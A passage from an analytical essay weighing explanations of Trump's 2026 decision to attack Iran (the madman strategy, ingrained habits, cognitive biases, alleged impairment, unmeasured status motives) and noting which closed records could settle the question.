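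Trump's advisers did not face the dangers that silenced Stalin's or Saddam's, and they did warn him, but weakly. Caine listed risks but declined to say whether he thought the war was a good idea. He sometimes went on to describe how long the United States could keep bombing, which Trump apparently took as cancelling out the risks. At the final meeting, on 26 February, Trump went round the table asking for opinions. Vice President Vance called the war a bad idea but promised to support it. The treasury and energy secretaries, who would have to manage the loss of Gulf oil, were absent, as was Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence. Several advisers said Trump had effectively decided weeks earlier.

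Whether the attack served Trump's goals depends on which goals he had. By early March, his administration had cited Iran's nuclear work, missiles, allied militias and theocracy, as well as Israel, among its reasons (Fortune, 2026). Rubio told Trump privately that they could destroy the missile programme but should not go to war for regime change. Even the narrower aim proved difficult, as Iran could reportedly field up to 70 percent of its pre-war mobile launchers by the spring ceasefire.

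Rubio also suggested that an Israeli attack had been coming anyway. According to Axios' *Rubio's war remarks blow open MAGA elites' Israel split* (2026), other officials corrected this and said Trump would have ordered the strikes regardless of Israel. The difference matters because, if Israel was going to attack whatever Trump did, he could not have prevented a war by holding back.

He did adjust once the war had begun. He accepted a ceasefire in April, listened to the Gulf leaders in May, and signed the memorandum in June. Axios' *Trump held Situation Room meeting on massive new Iran strikes* (2026) reports that his team discussed plans for "devastating strikes" in July. ABC News' *Why Trump held off on latest Iran escalation threat* (2026) reports that he held back after his advisers set out their concerns. In August he refused to extend the ceasefire deal, even as his administration reportedly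 opened a back channel to Iran, according to The Irish Times' *Iran threatens new offensive while Trump rules out extending ceasefire deal* (2026). The war's consequences evidently affected his later decisions, though he still expected pressure to make Iran yield.

### Four explanations of Trump's conduct

The British historian James Boys thinks Trump deliberately plays the madman. He told the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in June 2026 that Trump had announced the approach in 2016, in his first foreign-policy speech as a candidate. In that speech, Trump criticised Barack Obama's style of negotiation and said he wanted to be unpredictable. In Boys's view, a threat can work even if it leaves an opponent with only a 1 percent doubt. In his best example, Trump questioned whether he would defend NATO members, and the Europeans promised to spend more on defence.

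Trump's remarks support Boys's argument. According to a book quoted by Washington Monthly (2026), before his UN ambassador spoke to North Korean officials, he told her to "make them think I'm crazy". But European allies depended on American protection and could satisfy Trump with money, while Iran's rulers thought he might attack them even if they complied. This is the commitment problem McManus described. The ceasefire came within days of Trump's threat to Iran's civilisation, but Iran kept its hold on the strait. By September, the political scientist Drezner (2026) wrote in *Donald Trump Is No Longer Feared* that the president had lost credibility.

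The idea that Trump was performing for opponents also does not explain what he reportedly said in private. He had no reason to bluff Carlson or his own generals, and he seems to have been as confident with them as in public. Boys may be right about the threats without explaining the decision to go to war.

Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a Yale management professor and long-standing critic of Trump, thinks people are mistaking old habits for illness. In *The Truth About Donald Trump's Sanity*, Sonnenfeld (2026) understands why Trump's reversals and insults make people question his sanity, but considers his exaggeration and self-promotion "hardly new". He had already blamed Trump's values and his reliance on "the same tool kit", rather than his intelligence or sanity, in a January essay, *How Trump Outfoxed Himself*.

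Researchers could in principle test this explanation. If Sonnenfeld is right, Trump's speech and conduct in 2026 should be much the same as in comparable settings decades ago. Researchers could remove the dates from transcripts of his unscripted interviews and ask raters to score them for coherence. Finding that his habits are stable would not show that the war was a sensible choice. Even a person in perfect health who has often won by making an extreme demand and waiting may fail to learn from evidence and keep doing it against an opponent that would lose too much by giving in.

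In The Irish Times' *Why did the US enter this ill-conceived war with Iran?*, the psychologist Ian Robertson points to ordinary biases. One is the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's power over events, which he says is especially common among people in power. Another is attribution error. In one experiment, American and Chinese students watched a cartoon of a blue fish that sometimes swam with a group and sometimes scattered it. The Americans attributed what happened to the blue fish's abilities and intentions, while the Chinese attributed it to the other fish and the situation. Robertson thinks American leaders similarly trusted in heroic action and neglected how Iran's situation would shape its response.

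He also cites Carnegie Mellon research in which groups solved problems better when members shared talking time and could read one another's expressions. He contrasts this with Trump's televised cabinet meetings, where Trump does most of the talking. But those meetings are staged for the public, and on 26 February Trump at least asked everyone to speak.

The illusion of control fits the reported evidence well, particularly the answer to Carlson. But Robertson chose which biases to cite after the war had gone wrong, and most of them affect nearly everyone. Other presidents were subject to them too and heard arguments for attacking Iran, but did not start such a war. To explain why Trump did, Robertson would need to show that Trump is more prone to these biases than his predecessors were, or that his advisers did less to correct them.

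Others allege real impairment. In May, 36 health professionals wrote to Congress that Trump was in cognitive decline, according to *'He's a maniac'* (Rozsa, 2026), an article on the left-leaning site AlterNet. Alan Rusbridger, a former newspaper editor and not a doctor, claims in *We need to talk about Donald Trump’s mental health* (2026) that the president is mentally unwell. The objection behind the Goldwater rule applies to the health professionals unless they examined Trump. Trump's physician did report a perfect score on a cognitive screening test in April 2025, but the test is short and was taken ten months before the war.

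As with Eden, the alleged impairment would explain the war only if it existed in February 2026 and distorted a particular judgement. Netanyahu and Hegseth both favoured the attack, so a person could support it without being ill. Their comparison with Trump is imperfect, since Netanyahu had Israel's interests in mind and Hegseth owed his job to Trump. The available evidence is not enough to confirm or exclude impairment, but it shows that Trump could follow an intelligence briefing well enough to drop two of Netanyahu's four aims.

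### Zeitzoff's measurement problem

Trump's conduct has also made scholars wonder whether their theories still work. Hurst and Moore, two doctoral researchers in Britain, write that his tariffs are very hard to reconcile with the assumption of rationality. In August 2026 the political scientists Elizabeth Saunders and Mark Copelovitch discussed online why Trump had escalated a trade war with Canada, a close ally, while the United States was fighting Iran and already had trouble with inflation.

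Zeitzoff (2026), in *It’s a Mad World*, answers that the problem is what scholars measure. Standard models assume that leaders want money, re-election and power. They predict that a leader may start a conflict if voters dislike the target and he is likely to win, if he is unpopular and hopes a victory will rescue him, or if he can seize something valuable. A quarrel with Canada fits none of these very well.

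Thomas Zeitzoff recalls that his doctoral adviser, the leading rational-choice theorist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, used to tell him that leaders want power and money, "but they also care about other stuff". Leaders can also weigh status, grievance, reputation and legacy, which scholars have mostly left out because they are harder to measure than votes or oil. On this view, a choice may look irrational only because the observer has overlooked part of what the leader wanted.

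Zeitzoff acknowledges that early psychological studies of leaders' childhoods and personalities were sometimes glib and often unfalsifiable, and that they neglected institutions. He thinks Muammar Gaddafi's need to guard against coups explains more about his foreign policy than his habit of travelling with his own tent. Later researchers used surveys, experiments and new historical data to test whether factors such as lost status or a culture of honour make leaders more willing to fight.

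The argument is right about the older models, but analysts can use it to make any decision look rational if they add motives after the event. They can guard against this by requiring the same motive, with the same weight, to explain several choices. Let *w* be the number of points of power a leader would give up for one point of status. Suppose he starts a trade war that gains him 4 points of status and loses him 12 of power, which makes sense only if *w* is above 3. If in the same month he turns down a chance to gain 10 points of status for 20 of power, *w* must be below 2. No value fits both choices, so status cannot be the whole explanation. The analyst then has to find independent evidence of another motive or consider that the leader is choosing inconsistently.

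These numbers are invented, and nobody can yet measure a president's wish for status so precisely, but rough comparisons are possible. If Trump cares greatly about status, we should expect him to accept some material loss to avoid public humiliation, in disputes with both friends and enemies.

There is some evidence of such motives in the Iran war apart from the attack itself. Iran had plotted to kill Trump, and the New York Times reporters mention the appeal of becoming the first president to bring down the clerical government. Either motive would make him willing to attack with a lower chance of success, but neither explains why he thought the chance was high. Zeitzoff's argument helps explain what a leader wanted, but Trump's most doubtful judgement was that Iran would give in quickly, and wanting a legacy is no evidence for that.

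Trump's decision to attack would be irrational if he privately expected a long war, a closed strait and a defeat in the midterm elections, thought these would ruin the legacy he wanted, and ordered the attack anyway. It would also be irrational if he had lost the ability to connect warnings of these outcomes with his choice. Nobody has produced good evidence of either. According to existing accounts, he dismissed the warnings because he was sure of winning.

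### What the closed records could change

Historians would most like to see the intelligence briefing of 12 February and a contemporary record of the meeting on 26 February. If the written warnings about the strait were vague or gave its closure a low probability, Trump's error would look more like an honest miscalculation. If they were as blunt as his advisers now say, he believed what he wanted to believe. Private estimates from the days before the attack would be especially useful, because nobody yet knew how the war would go. Assessing the allegations of decline would require full medical records, with tests repeated over several years.

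There is even less evidence from Tehran. Iran had planned to fight in a decentralised way if it lost its leaders, so some of the first attacks on the Gulf states may have followed standing orders that Khamenei had approved months earlier. If so, they would be evidence of how Iran's rulers reasoned before the war, but little evidence of their successors' judgement. Outsiders also do not know who ordered the attacks on shipping in July, or whether anyone warned that these would bring back the blockade. Dempsey and the analysts of 2007 were describing a government under Ali Khamenei, and there are only nine months of evidence on whether his son, or the commanders around him, weigh consequences in the same way.
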